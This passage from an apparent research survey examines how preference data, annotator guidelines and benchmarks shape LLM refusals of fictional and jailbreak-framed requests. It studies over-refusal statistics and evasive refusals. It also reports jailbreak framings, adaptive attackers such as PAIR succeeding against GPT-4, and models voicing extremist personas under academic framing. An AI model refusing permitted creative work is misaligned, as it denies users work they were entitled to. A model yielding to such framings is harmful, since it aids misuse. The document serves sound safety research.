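| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.5% → 31.1% | 0.1% → under 0.1% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 5.3% | 12.2% → 31.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 25.1% → 8.7% | 1.8% → 24.6% |

GPT-OSS and Qwen refused more harmless prompts when the prompts had a jailbreak framing, as one would expect if training had taught them to treat such framings as a sign of harm. With these framings, the two Apertus models, open models from Switzerland, refused fewer harmless prompts and answered more harmful ones. The framings seem to have weakened their refusals in general, so the Apertus models probably need more framed harmful prompts in their training data, while GPT-OSS and Qwen need more framed harmless ones.

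## What annotators are told to prefer when a request is fictional

Annotator guidelines, the written rules for choosing the better reply, help determine what a model learns from the framed prompts in a dataset. Depending on these rules, the same request for a story can teach the model to refuse or to write fiction.

### One scene, four replies

Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a confidence trickster persuades a retired teacher to hand over her savings. A developer has four replies to compare:

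- The refusal declines in one sentence.
- The hedged scene tells the story, but opens with a warning about fraud, interrupts the dialogue with advice and ends with a helpline number.
- The vivid scene shows the trickster's charm and the teacher's growing doubt, but leaves out most of the pitch.
- The scripted scene contains the whole pitch, with an answer to every objection the teacher might raise. A reader could use it on a real phone call.

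Under a harm-first guideline, annotators choose the reply least likely to contribute to harm and consider quality only to break ties. They would rank the refusal first, followed by the hedged scene, the vivid scene and the scripted scene. Under a helpfulness-first guideline, they choose the reply that best fulfils the request, and would reverse the ranking if they value realism.

Under a third option, the real-world-use guideline, annotators consider what a reader could do with the text outside the story. They prefer any reply that would not help someone commit fraud to one that would, and otherwise choose the more useful reply. They therefore rank the vivid scene first, followed by the hedged scene, the refusal and the scripted scene.

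Four replies make six preference pairs. The table shows the winner of each.

| Pair | Harm-first | Helpfulness-first | Real-world use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or hedged scene | Refusal | Hedged scene | Hedged scene |
| Refusal or vivid scene | Refusal | Vivid scene | Vivid scene |
| Hedged or vivid scene | Hedged scene | Vivid scene | Vivid scene |
| Refusal or scripted scene | Refusal | Scripted scene | Refusal |
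| Hedged or scripted scene | Hedged scene | Scripted scene | Hedged scene |
| Vivid or scripted scene | Vivid scene | Scripted scene | Vivid scene |

The harm-first and helpfulness-first guidelines give opposite labels for every pair. The real-world-use guideline matches the harm-first label when one of the replies is the scripted scene, and the helpfulness-first label otherwise.

A good guideline can therefore have no effect if the developer compares the wrong replies. Some models tend either to refuse or to write out the full pitch, so most of their pairs would set a refusal against the scripted scene. Annotators would prefer the refusal under both the harm-first and the real-world-use guidelines, so both would produce the same data. To teach the model to write the vivid scene, the developer needs pairs that include it. Irpan and colleagues paired each refusal with a harmful answer, so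 training on their pairs never rewards a safe piece of fiction.

The pair with the vivid and scripted scenes marks the boundary most precisely, because both scenes are fiction and differ mainly in the pitch. It may also be the hardest pair to train on, since DPO backfired when Razin and colleagues used it on pairs of very similar replies, most of which consisted of two refusals.

Confidence tricks are also harder to judge than burglary. A novelist can be vague about how a lock is picked without spoiling the scene, but a confidence trick is mostly talk, and dialogue convincing enough to make the scene good can also be used in a real fraud. Two careful annotators could apply the real-world-use guideline to the same scene and disagree about whether it contains a script.

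### Published rules on fiction and personas

For Llama 2, Meta had annotators compare replies under separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and trained a reward model on each set of judgements. The safety data contained no pair in which an unsafe reply was preferred to a safe one, so an unsafe scripted scene could not have been preferred to a refusal. But in 47% of the safety pairs, both replies were safe. Such a pair could consist of a refusal and a vivid scene, and annotators could not choose between them by ruling out an unsafe reply.

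Meta also had annotators write example replies for supervised fine-tuning. It told them to address any immediate safety concerns, then explain the risks, then give further information if possible. This order makes sense for a question about mixing cleaning products, but following it for the novelist's request would produce something like the hedged scene.

OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI described the first draft, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), as guidelines for the researchers and data labelers who create training data from human feedback, though it had not yet used that draft in this way. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) covers fiction under several rules, and the effect of a fictional framing depends on the content.

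| Content | Does a fictional framing make it acceptable? |
|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | No, whether fictional or real |
| Detailed, actionable steps for illicit or harmful activities | No, regardless of context |
| Erotica and extreme gore | Sometimes, in suitable artistic contexts |
| Invented statistics | Yes, for example in a satirical article |
| Swearing | Yes, for example when the user asks for a realistic pirate |

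A request for a story does not automatically create an artistic context suitable for explicit content. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people on a train, and the compliant reply keeps the tension but leaves out explicit detail.

Under these rules, annotators should prefer the vivid scene to the scripted one. They should also mark down a reply that asks the novelist to prove she is writing a book, because OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions when a user's intent is unclear, and never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

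OpenAI accepts that framing can change the right answer. A model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but it may tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, as long as it leaves out detailed instructions. A thief could pose as a shopkeeper, which OpenAI calls "not ideal", but OpenAI considers it impractical to withhold everything that someone might misuse.

OpenAI also tells its models not to let a user confuse them into playing a different persona as a way around higher-level instructions. But a model can often refuse in the form the user asked for. In one example, a user asks for the steps of an anthrax attack in iambic pentameter. OpenAI marks a reply that declines in verse as compliant and a stock one-line refusal as a violation. An annotator who checked only whether the model refused would see no difference between the two.

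Many examples in the Model Spec work like preference pairs, with one reply marked compliant and another marked as a violation, though a few replies are labelled "minor issues" instead. When a user writes that they want to shoot someone, a bare refusal has minor issues, while a reply that encourages them to talk to someone is compliant. The Model Spec doesn't settle some comparisons. For the same request for sexual fiction about a minor, OpenAI marks a flat refusal as compliant in one place and, in another, a refusal that offers a non-sexual story about the consequences. An annotator choosing between them would have to rely on OpenAI's general preference for refusals that offer something useful.

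OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which models should refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play. In August 2026, it clarified which relational interactions with teenagers are appropriate. OpenAI announced no change to the rules on fiction for adults in either update.

When the rules depend on the user's age, one prompt can have two correct labels. The better reply to a request for violent role-play might be a refusal if the user is 15 and a scene if the user is 40. Unless the training example includes the user's age, the labels will seem to contradict each other.

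Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies more on judgement, which suits a model that has learned to reason about its rules. Anthropic lists refusing to engage with hypotheticals or fiction, adding needless caveats and lecturing as familiar forms of excessive caution. If a user wants a realistic portrayal of a crime, Claude should weigh the value of creative work against the chance that someone could use the information to do harm. Anthropic compares Claude to an actor who can play many parts while keeping the same values, and wants Claude to resist role-play meant to undermine its values.

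Annotators would probably prefer the vivid scene under either company's rules. OpenAI's test, whether a reply contains detailed and actionable steps, is easier to apply consistently. Anthropic's approach gives annotators more room to consider how much a reader could learn from the scene beyond what any crime novel would teach.

### Whether models follow published rules

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 generated prompts to test each rule, and the researchers selected 20 per rule. A model then judged whether each reply followed the rule.

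In the main comparison, each company's own model judged that company's replies, on the reasoning that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules according to its developer's judge. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. The scores are not a fair ranking because each company faced different rules. Anthropic's dated from 2023 and Google's from 2022.

Some failures came from the rules themselves. In dangerous situations, OpenAI's models were supposed to try to prevent harm but give only generic advice and a disclaimer. When several models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked the replies as violations, although CPR could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the judges had followed the rule's narrow wording and missed its purpose. If annotators had labelled preference pairs the same way, a model trained on them would have learned to withhold the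 instructions. A rule against "explaining crimes" could harm detective fiction in the same way.

In OpenAI's own test, the judge also gets a short rubric for each prompt, stating what compliance means in that case. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 prompts covering all the Model Spec's rules for text. They found that rubrics made the judgements more accurate, although in theory the Model Spec should be enough. They checked the rubrics against human-labelled replies, and when the two disagreed, they looked for a mistake in the rubric, the automated judgement or the human label. A rubric for the novelist's request might specify how much of the pitch the scene may include.

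GPT-4o complied with the rules on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe used everyday situations and left adversarial prompts for later versions, so the scores are weak evidence about whether a model follows its rules when a user tries to get around them with a persona. Neither their overall scores nor those in *SpecEval* measure fiction separately.

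### Evasive replies and disagreement

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported that an earlier Anthropic assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. After one objectionable message, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. They attributed this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful prompts.

Even careful workers may have chosen the refusal, because an empty reply will usually be the less harmful of two. Bai and colleagues later told workers to prefer the less evasive reply when both were equally harmless. Under that instruction, a worker who considers both replies harmless would choose the vivid scene, but one who sees some risk in the scene would still choose the refusal.

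Annotators often disagree on such judgements. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, another Anthropic paper from 2022, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. Aroyo and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called DICES to preserve disagreement about safety. For one part, more than 100 people rated each of 350 conversations, and the researchers kept the individual ratings.

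People find it easier to agree on what a reply does than on which reply is better. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two researchers classified 100 replies and agreed perfectly on whether the model had complied and on what reason it gave for refusing. Both had helped develop the categories and had settled disagreements over three rounds of practice, so ordinary annotators would probably agree less. Guideline writers could still have annotators answer similar factual questions, such as whether the scene contains a complete pitch, before choosing the better reply.

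Models can do much of this classification, but they are less reliable on some of the features that matter for fiction. GPT-5.5 matched the human verdict 95% of the time on whether the model had complied, but only 83% of the time on whether a reply that did not comply had provided a substantive alternative, such as a scene that leaves out the dangerous part.

Disagreement matters because training can turn a weak majority into a strong preference. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators prefer the refusal to the vivid scene, and the developer trains on all 100 judgements with DPO. The loss on this pair is lowest when:

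β · log(new odds / old odds) = log(0.6 / 0.4)

The odds, measured before and after training, are the probability of the refusal divided by the probability of the scene. The right side is about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the logarithm on the left must be about 4.05, so the odds rise by a factor of about 58. A model that was equally likely to write either reply before training would write the refusal about 58 times as often as the scene afterward, even though 40% of the annotators preferred the scene.

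Training usually stops before it reaches this point, and other pairs also affect the result. But a developer who keeps only the majority verdict makes the problem worse by discarding any record that some annotators preferred the scene. If annotators disagree mostly because they read the guideline differently, clearer rules or a rubric for each prompt may help more than extra annotators.

### How the wording of a refusal affects training

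Even when refusing is right, the wording of the refusal can affect how the model treats harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides refusals into a refusal statement, which is a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request," and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request.

The researchers fine-tuned four base models, which had no previous chat training, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. They kept the prompts the same but varied whether the replies contained only a refusal statement, only a rationale, or a statement followed by a rationale. A Llama model trained on both parts refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the version trained on rationales alone gave instructions.

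The table shows results for two of the models. The harmless prompts contain alarming words, and Kim and Kim counted partial refusals and overly cautious replies as failures to answer. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests stated directly, while the WildJailbreak test uses framed ones.

| Model | Training replies | Harmless prompts answered | Harmful answers: AdvBench | Harmful answers: MaliciousInstruct | Harmful answers: WildJailbreak |
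|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statement | 46% | 3% | 2% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rationale | 65% | 2% | 6% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 40% | 2% | 2% | 19% |
| Mistral-7B | Statement | 55% | 5% | 1% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B | Rationale | 76% | 4% | 6% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | Both | 52% | 1% | 0% | 16% |

Removing the refusal statement helped both models answer many more harmless prompts. It did not make them more vulnerable to framed attacks, but harmful answers on MaliciousInstruct rose slightly for both. Scores on tests of general ability changed little.

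The position of the statement mattered too. Llama answered 40% of the harmless prompts when the statement came at the beginning of the training replies and 56% when it came at the end. Kim and Kim suggest that a stock sentence encourages the model to rely on superficial cues. Many different harmful prompts lead to replies that open with the same few words, so alarming words in a prompt can become refusal triggers of the kind Xue and colleagues described.

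A rationale works better if it names the problem. In one comparison, Llama answered 63% of harmless prompts after training on rationales that referred vaguely to "this kind of behavior", and 75% after training on rationales that mentioned the requested act, such as counterfeiting money. Harmful answers also rose, from 3% to 4% on AdvBench and from 2% to 5% on MaliciousInstruct.

For fiction, a specific rationale might explain that the requested pitch would work on a real victim. Unlike a stock apology, this gives the model a reason to distinguish a scene that includes the pitch from other scenes about fraud. However, Kim and Kim used supervised fine-tuning, and their harmless prompts were mostly short questions, not stories. They did not test whether annotators should prefer a specific rationale to a stock refusal in preference pairs. Both responses in such a pair would be refusals, and Razin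 and colleagues saw DPO weaken refusals when trained on pairs of this kind.

Explaining a refusal can also insult the user. Li and colleagues gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found that most models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, often presenting the request as wrong. This could shame or provoke users, though the study did not measure their reactions. In earlier user studies that Li and colleagues cite, people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or redirected them. A guideline can reward explanations and still penalise moralising. For example, a novelist who asks for too much detail about a fraud needs to know what the model left out, without being told that fraud is wrong.

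### From refusals to safe completions

Under an earlier version of OpenAI's rules, which Ahmed and colleagues tested, a refusal was usually supposed to contain only a brief apology and a brief statement that the model could not help. GPT-4.1 followed this rule well, but Claude models often broke it because their refusals were long and could seem judgemental.

In September 2025, OpenAI changed the rule to favour "safe completion", in which the model briefly explains why it cannot answer in full, then gives as much safe help as it can. A flat refusal remains appropriate in some cases, such as when a user states an illicit purpose. A one-sentence refusal could therefore win a comparison under the old rule but lose it under the new one, so models trained on older preference data can still learn a rule that the developer has dropped.

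*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes the training method behind the change. The model learns from judgements about its reply, rather than deciding from the prompt whether to answer or refuse. Training penalises unsafe replies and rewards safe ones for being helpful. In the novelist's case, this gives the same ranking as the real-world-use guideline, with the vivid scene first and the scripted scene last.

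OpenAI says its models have preferred safe completions in most cases since GPT-5. Guo and Wolfe measured 80% compliance with the Model Spec for o3, an earlier reasoning model, and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Safe completions may have contributed to the increase, but the score covers every part of the Model Spec, and the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI also changed the rules after it trained the older models, which puts those models at a disadvantage.

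Safe completions make annotation harder because annotators can no longer judge a reply by its opening. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who wants to build a bomb asks for its volume. The model declines but then gives the calculation, and OpenAI marks the reply as a violation. Dai and colleagues found the same failure in their attacks. In fiction, the equivalent would be a character who refuses to explain a fraud and then describes every step of it.

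Fiction also complicates the instruction to explain what is missing. The vivid scene leaves out most of the pitch, and the novelist might mistake the omission for weak writing. A short note after the scene would explain the omission, but an annotator could confuse it with the kind of warning that makes the hedged scene worse. The guideline therefore has to specify whether such a note counts for or against a reply.

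## How robustness and over-refusal are measured

Developers use benchmarks to find out whether a change to their preference data made refusals more reliable or only more frequent. The best-known over-refusal benchmarks consist mostly of short questions, so a good score on them is weak evidence about how a model handles fiction.

### Short questions with alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten harmless questions, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with a second, harmless meaning, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Other types cover definitions and historical events. The set also includes 200 harmful questions, made by slightly editing the harmless ones, to identify models that answer everything.

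Fiction comes up in two of the ten types. One places alarming words in a safe context, such as building a weapon in Minecraft or blowing up a fake hospital for a film. The other asks for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Every prompt is a single English question, and no type involves role-play or writing a story. Even so, some models refused many of these questions in 2023. With its original system message, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 safe-context questions. GPT-4 fully refused 13 of the 25 questions about fictional characters, but only 3 of the other 225.

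By 2024, Llama-3-70B answered nearly all the harmless XSTest questions. The researchers behind *OR-Bench* wanted a larger and harder test, so they automated the writing:

1. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote about 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories.
2. It rewrote each one as five prompts that sound risky but should be harmless.
3. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro voted on whether each rewrite was harmless.
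4. If they voted against a prompt, another model answered it, and the prompt stayed in if the judges considered the answer safe.

This produced 80,000 harmless prompts. The researchers chose about 1,000 of them as a hard subset because several leading models refused them. Another 600 prompts are harmful.

The largest of these benchmarks leaves out most of the requests a novelist would make. In early attempts, Mixtral often made a prompt "harmless" by moving the crime into a film, so the researchers told it not to use fictional framings. A few prompts still touch on fiction, such as one about making a prop knife for a play.

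Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89). Claude 3 Opus refused 91.0% of the hard subset and GPT-4o refused 6.7%. The selection method for that subset exaggerates over-refusal, so the full set is a better guide to normal use.

### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

Two datasets test framed harmless prompts directly. WildJailbreak holds out 250 of these prompts for testing, alongside 2,000 framed harmful ones. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced the other dataset, WildGuardMix, to train and test a classifier that detects harm and refusals. The WildGuardMix test set started with 1,725 pairs of prompts and replies, and covers harmful and harmless prompts, both plain and framed.

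Rao and colleagues made their framed harmless prompts with the WildJailbreak method, so both datasets include role-play and hypotheticals, but as tactics for getting around a refusal.

Models refuse harmless prompts much more often when the prompts use these framings. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Llama-3-8B, before any extra training, refused 4.5% of the plain harmless prompts in WildGuardMix and 20.2% of the framed ones. It refused 22.4% of the framed harmless prompts in WildJailbreak.

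| Test | Harmless prompts | How researchers made them | Role-play or fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Wrote single questions by hand | Games, films and fictional characters, but no role-play or story-writing |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 | Had a model rewrite harmful prompts | Mostly excluded |
| WildJailbreak | 250 framed | Had models add attack tactics to harmless questions | Included as attack tactics |
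| WildGuardMix | Part of 1,725 prompt-reply pairs | Used the WildJailbreak method for framed prompts | Included as attack tactics |

The tests are less independent than they look, because GPT-4 based some of the harmless questions in both WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix on XSTest's ten types. Framed harmless prompts can also be odd. For example, hardly any real user would lose out if a model refused the coded question about left-handed people.

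### Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers

The simplest test of robustness to harmful requests is a fixed set of prompts, which anyone can rerun to compare models. But a model can do well because its training data resembled the test. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports that a model fine-tuned on WildJailbreak gave harmful answers to 1.7% of the framed harmful prompts in WildJailbreak's own test set, but to 14.0% of the prompts in an older collection of persona prompts known as "Do Anything Now".

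An adaptive attacker, such as PAIR, changes its prompts in response to the model under test. Researchers usually count the attack as successful if any attempt works, so its success rate is the share of requests that the attacker eventually gets answered. A fixed test measures the share of prompts that work when each is tried once. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, PAIR succeeded against GPT-4 on 78.6% of 159 harmful requests and needed about ten attempts on average.

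Even an attacker who only repeats the same prompt has an advantage over a fixed test. The researchers behind *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* sampled 64 replies from Llama-3-8B to each of 5,000 framed harmful prompts. The model never answered 2,607 of them harmfully and always answered 5 harmfully. For the other 2,388, the result varied from one reply to the next. If a prompt works with probability p, the chance that it works at least once in k independent tries is:

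P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A test with one reply per prompt would usually miss an adversarial prompt that works 5% of the time. Over 20 tries, the prompt would work at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Adaptive tests also show whether training has fixed a weakness or only blocked the known prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues, for example, reran their search on the model they had fine-tuned. But the results of adaptive tests depend on the attacker's skill and budget, which makes them hard to compare across studies.

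Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the tests it ran before release, describes an attacker that can call the model 400 times per task. The attacker learns when a safeguard has blocked it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation. An automatic check determines whether it achieved a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files, so no judge has to interpret the replies. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

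Gray Swan, a security company, ran its own automated attacker on 200 harmful or dual-use questions and obtained useful information on two of them. Both tests concern cybersecurity and include classifiers that run outside the model, so they are poor evidence of how training on preference data affected the model's handling of stories.

Searches for harmless prompts that a particular model refuses are less common. *OR-Bench* mentions one such tool, PHTest. Without such a search, a developer may test refusals against an attacker that keeps looking for weaknesses, but test over-refusal on a fixed public list.

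### Labels and judges

Every benchmark needs someone to decide which prompts are harmful. For the WildGuardMix test set, three people labelled each item, and the researchers used the majority label. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Annotators agreed most on whether the reply was a refusal, with a kappa of 0.72, compared with 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 for whether the reply was harmful. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two annotators agreed 77.5% of the time.

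Labels for fictional prompts are easier to dispute. Röttger and colleagues suggest that it may be worth refusing questions such as how to stage a massacre for a TV show, if that blocks simple jailbreaks. Under OpenAI's current rules, a model should answer as long as it leaves out actionable detail. Each prompt in a benchmark needs a single label, so a model trained under a different guideline will seem to make mistakes.

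Automatic labelling adds errors. The three models that voted on whether OR-Bench prompts were harmful let through 16% of those that experts labelled harmful. The OR-Bench paper estimates that if 10% of the prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% would be harmful afterward. The share could be higher in the hard subset, because leading models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts. The benchmark would count these correct refusals as over-refusals.

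Measured refusal rates also depend on how the replies are classified. Röttger and colleagues classified them by hand, then tried two automatic methods. One searched for typical opening phrases and counted a reply about a dead hamster as a refusal because it began by saying sorry. The table compares the methods' results for Llama 2 with its original system message, with partial refusals counted as refusals.

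| Method | Refusals of harmless XSTest questions |
|---|---:|
| People | 59.6% |
| Phrase search | 48.4% |
| GPT-4 as judge | 36.0% |

All three methods agreed on which model refused most and which refused least, so automatic scores may be good enough for a rough ranking. They are less reliable for deciding whether a model refuses 35% or 60% of harmless questions.

Later judges detected refusals more accurately. Rao and colleagues tested refusal detectors on a set of replies to XSTest questions and scored them with F1, which penalises both missed refusals and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. A phrase search scored 71.0, their own classifier 92.8 and GPT-4 98.1. While building the classifier, they found that most of the difficult replies complied but added caveats or warnings, as the hedged version of the novelist's fraud scene does.

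Classifiers that judge harm also make errors on long role-play prompts. Each makes different errors, so *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* uses a majority vote of three. Irpan and colleagues relied on Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, so it judged replies from retrained versions of itself.

### How much a small sample can show

Irpan and colleagues measured over-refusal with 86 XSTest questions and 105 framed harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. To see how precise a sample of 105 can be, suppose a model answers 75% of them. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p measured on n prompts is:

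margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 105) ≈ 0.083

The interval therefore runs from about 67% to 83%, or 8 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 800 prompts. For a single XSTest type, which has 25 questions, the margin would be 17 points.

After one version of consistency training, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 75.5% of the harmless prompts on average (interval 66.5–83.8%). After another version, it answered 88.3% (interval 81.8–94.2%). The intervals overlap despite a gap of almost 13 points. Both versions received the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would give a more precise estimate of the difference than comparing intervals.

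The same experiment used 3,108 harmful prompts, and for the first version, the interval for the attack success rate was only 4.7–6.8%. With such an uneven split, a developer can estimate how much safer the model has become much more precisely than how many harmless requests it now refuses.

The formula also assumes that prompts are independent. Up to five OR-Bench prompts can come from the same harmful original, so its 80,000 prompts provide less information than 80,000 independent ones would. A larger sample also doesn't correct wrong labels or remove prompts that no real user would write.

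### Answering badly

A refusal rate does not measure the quality of answers. Röttger and colleagues counted any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant. Irpan and colleagues note that their tests also measured only whether the model refused. A model that wrote a lifeless summary in place of every vivid scene could therefore still have an over-refusal rate of 0%.

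Some researchers collect more detail. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) graded replies to harmless instructions from 1 to 5. A reply that complied but added needless warnings received a 2, and one that did only part of the task because of misplaced safety concerns received a 3. They counted only replies that scored 4 or 5 in their over-refusal rate. Applied to fiction, the full scale would separate the hedged scene from the vivid one, but the over-refusal rate would count neither.

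Other benchmarks test how well a model portrays a character. Preference data could make a model's stories worse without changing its attack success rate or over-refusal rate, so a developer who doesn't run one of these benchmarks might miss the decline.

### Where current models stand

In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic reports results for five recent Claude models on harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic tested the models without the separate classifiers it uses in its products, both with no system message and with the one used on Claude.ai, its chat service, where Mythos 5 is not available.

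| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests, no system message | Refusals of harmless requests, no system message | Safe replies to harmful requests, Claude.ai | Refusals of harmless requests, Claude.ai |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
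| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | – | – |

The system message made every model safer and slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, so each score depends on both the model and its instructions. Anthropic graded replies to harmful requests strictly. Many of the replies it counted against Fable 5.1 discouraged drug use but included practical details meant to reduce harm.

Refusal rates this close to zero make it hard to tell models apart. They also may not hold for framed prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues tested four models, and jailbreak framings made two of them refuse far more harmless prompts.

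Anthropic's results for these requests include no separate score for fiction or role-play. However, its reviewers noticed that in conversations about violent extremism, Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with fewer outside safeguards) was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to voice an extremist persona when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic had seen a similar susceptibility to fiction and role-play in Opus 5. The reviewers did not report whether the models also refused harmless versions of such requests. The scores are now one version old, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade on November 9.

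Users also run into refusals that these scores leave out. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Those blocks come from classifiers outside the model, so changing its preference data would not have removed them. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how outside evaluators of Fable 5 had to decide whether to count such blocks as failures, so two evaluators could report different results for the same model.

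Independent tests have produced worse results, though on a different task. Nakao and Takemoto gave 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot to 72 models released up to April 2026. On average, the models' responses broke at least one principle of medical ethics 54.4% of the time. The median rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open ones.

The study shares several of the weaknesses above. GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, also wrote the harmless versions of the instructions and judged all the replies. The researchers checked only 45 replies by hand. One supposedly harmful instruction was to increase a patient's oxygen supply immediately, which could be right or wrong depending on who gives the order. None of the instructions involved fiction.

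## Mixing harmful and harmless framed prompts

Two studies varied the mix of training prompts and measured how often models complied with harmful framed requests and refused harmless ones. In both, training on framed harmful prompts alone made models refuse far more harmless requests. Adding framed harmless prompts reversed nearly all of this increase in the first study, but only between a third and a little over half of it in the second. Both studies used supervised fine-tuning, so the effects could differ in size under DPO.

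### WildJailbreak with some types left out

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a base model with no chat training, on 500,000 examples. Of these, 300,000 were general instructions and 200,000 came from WildJailbreak, with 50,000 for each of the four types of prompt. GPT-3.5 wrote the replies. For each framed harmful prompt, the researchers reused GPT-3.5's refusal of the plain request inside it, so Llama learned to give the same reply with and without the framing.

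They then repeated the training with some types left out. The table shows the results on five tests. The framed test prompts come from WildJailbreak, the plain harmful ones from HarmBench, the plain harmless ones from XSTest, and the persona prompts from the older "Do Anything Now" collection.

| WildJailbreak prompts in training | Harmful answers, framed | Refusals, framed harmless | Harmful answers, plain | Refusals, plain harmless | Harmful answers, persona prompts |
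|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 59.1% | 8.4% | 66.0% |
| All four types | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 8.8% | 14.0% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 6.4% | 43.7% |
| Plain harmful only | 58.2% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 10.4% | 49.3% |
| Framed, harmful and harmless | 2.5% | 2.8% | 20.8% | 6.8% | 16.0% |
| Framed harmful only | 1.0% | 54.8% | 32.1% | 7.2% | 44.3% |

Refusals learned from plain prompts carried over only partly to framed ones, and vice versa. The model trained on both harmful and harmless plain prompts had the best score on plain harmful requests, but it still gave harmful answers to 57.5% of the framed ones. Models trained only on framed prompts gave harmful answers to 20.8% or 32.1% of plain harmful requests.

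The model trained on framed harmful prompts alone was slightly safer on the framed test than the model trained on all four types (1.0% against 1.7%). But it refused 137 of the 250 framed harmless prompts (54.8%), while the model trained on all four types refused 4. This over-refusal did not show up on XSTest, where the model trained on framed harmful prompts alone refused 7.2% of the harmless questions and the model trained on all four types refused 8.8%.

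The framed harmless prompts also seem to have made the model safer against the persona prompts, which come from a different source than the training data. The model trained on framed harmful prompts alone answered 44.3% of the persona prompts harmfully, about as many as the model trained only on plain prompts. With framed harmless prompts added, this fell to 16.0%. One possible explanation is that a model can learn to refuse WildJailbreak's attacks by recognising their style, which helps little against attacks in another style. Harmless prompts in the same style make that shortcut useless. However, this compares only two models, and a further test with simple jailbreak templates found almost no difference between them.

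The near-perfect scores on framed prompts are probably too optimistic, because the same generator produced the training and test prompts. The score on persona prompts is a better guide to performance against attacks from other sources, but the researchers had no equivalent check for over-refusal, such as a set of story requests from real users.

General ability hardly changed. The model trained on all four types of prompt had a win rate of 74.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, compared with 75.9% for the model trained without any safety data.

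### A weaker repair on Llama 3

The second study, *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, used models that had already learned to refuse. The researchers ranked framed harmful prompts by how many of the model's 64 replies to each were harmful. They trained Llama-3-8B on the 1,194 hardest prompts, each of which had drawn harmful replies at least 9% of the time. They paired each prompt with one of the model's own replies that the judges had considered safe.

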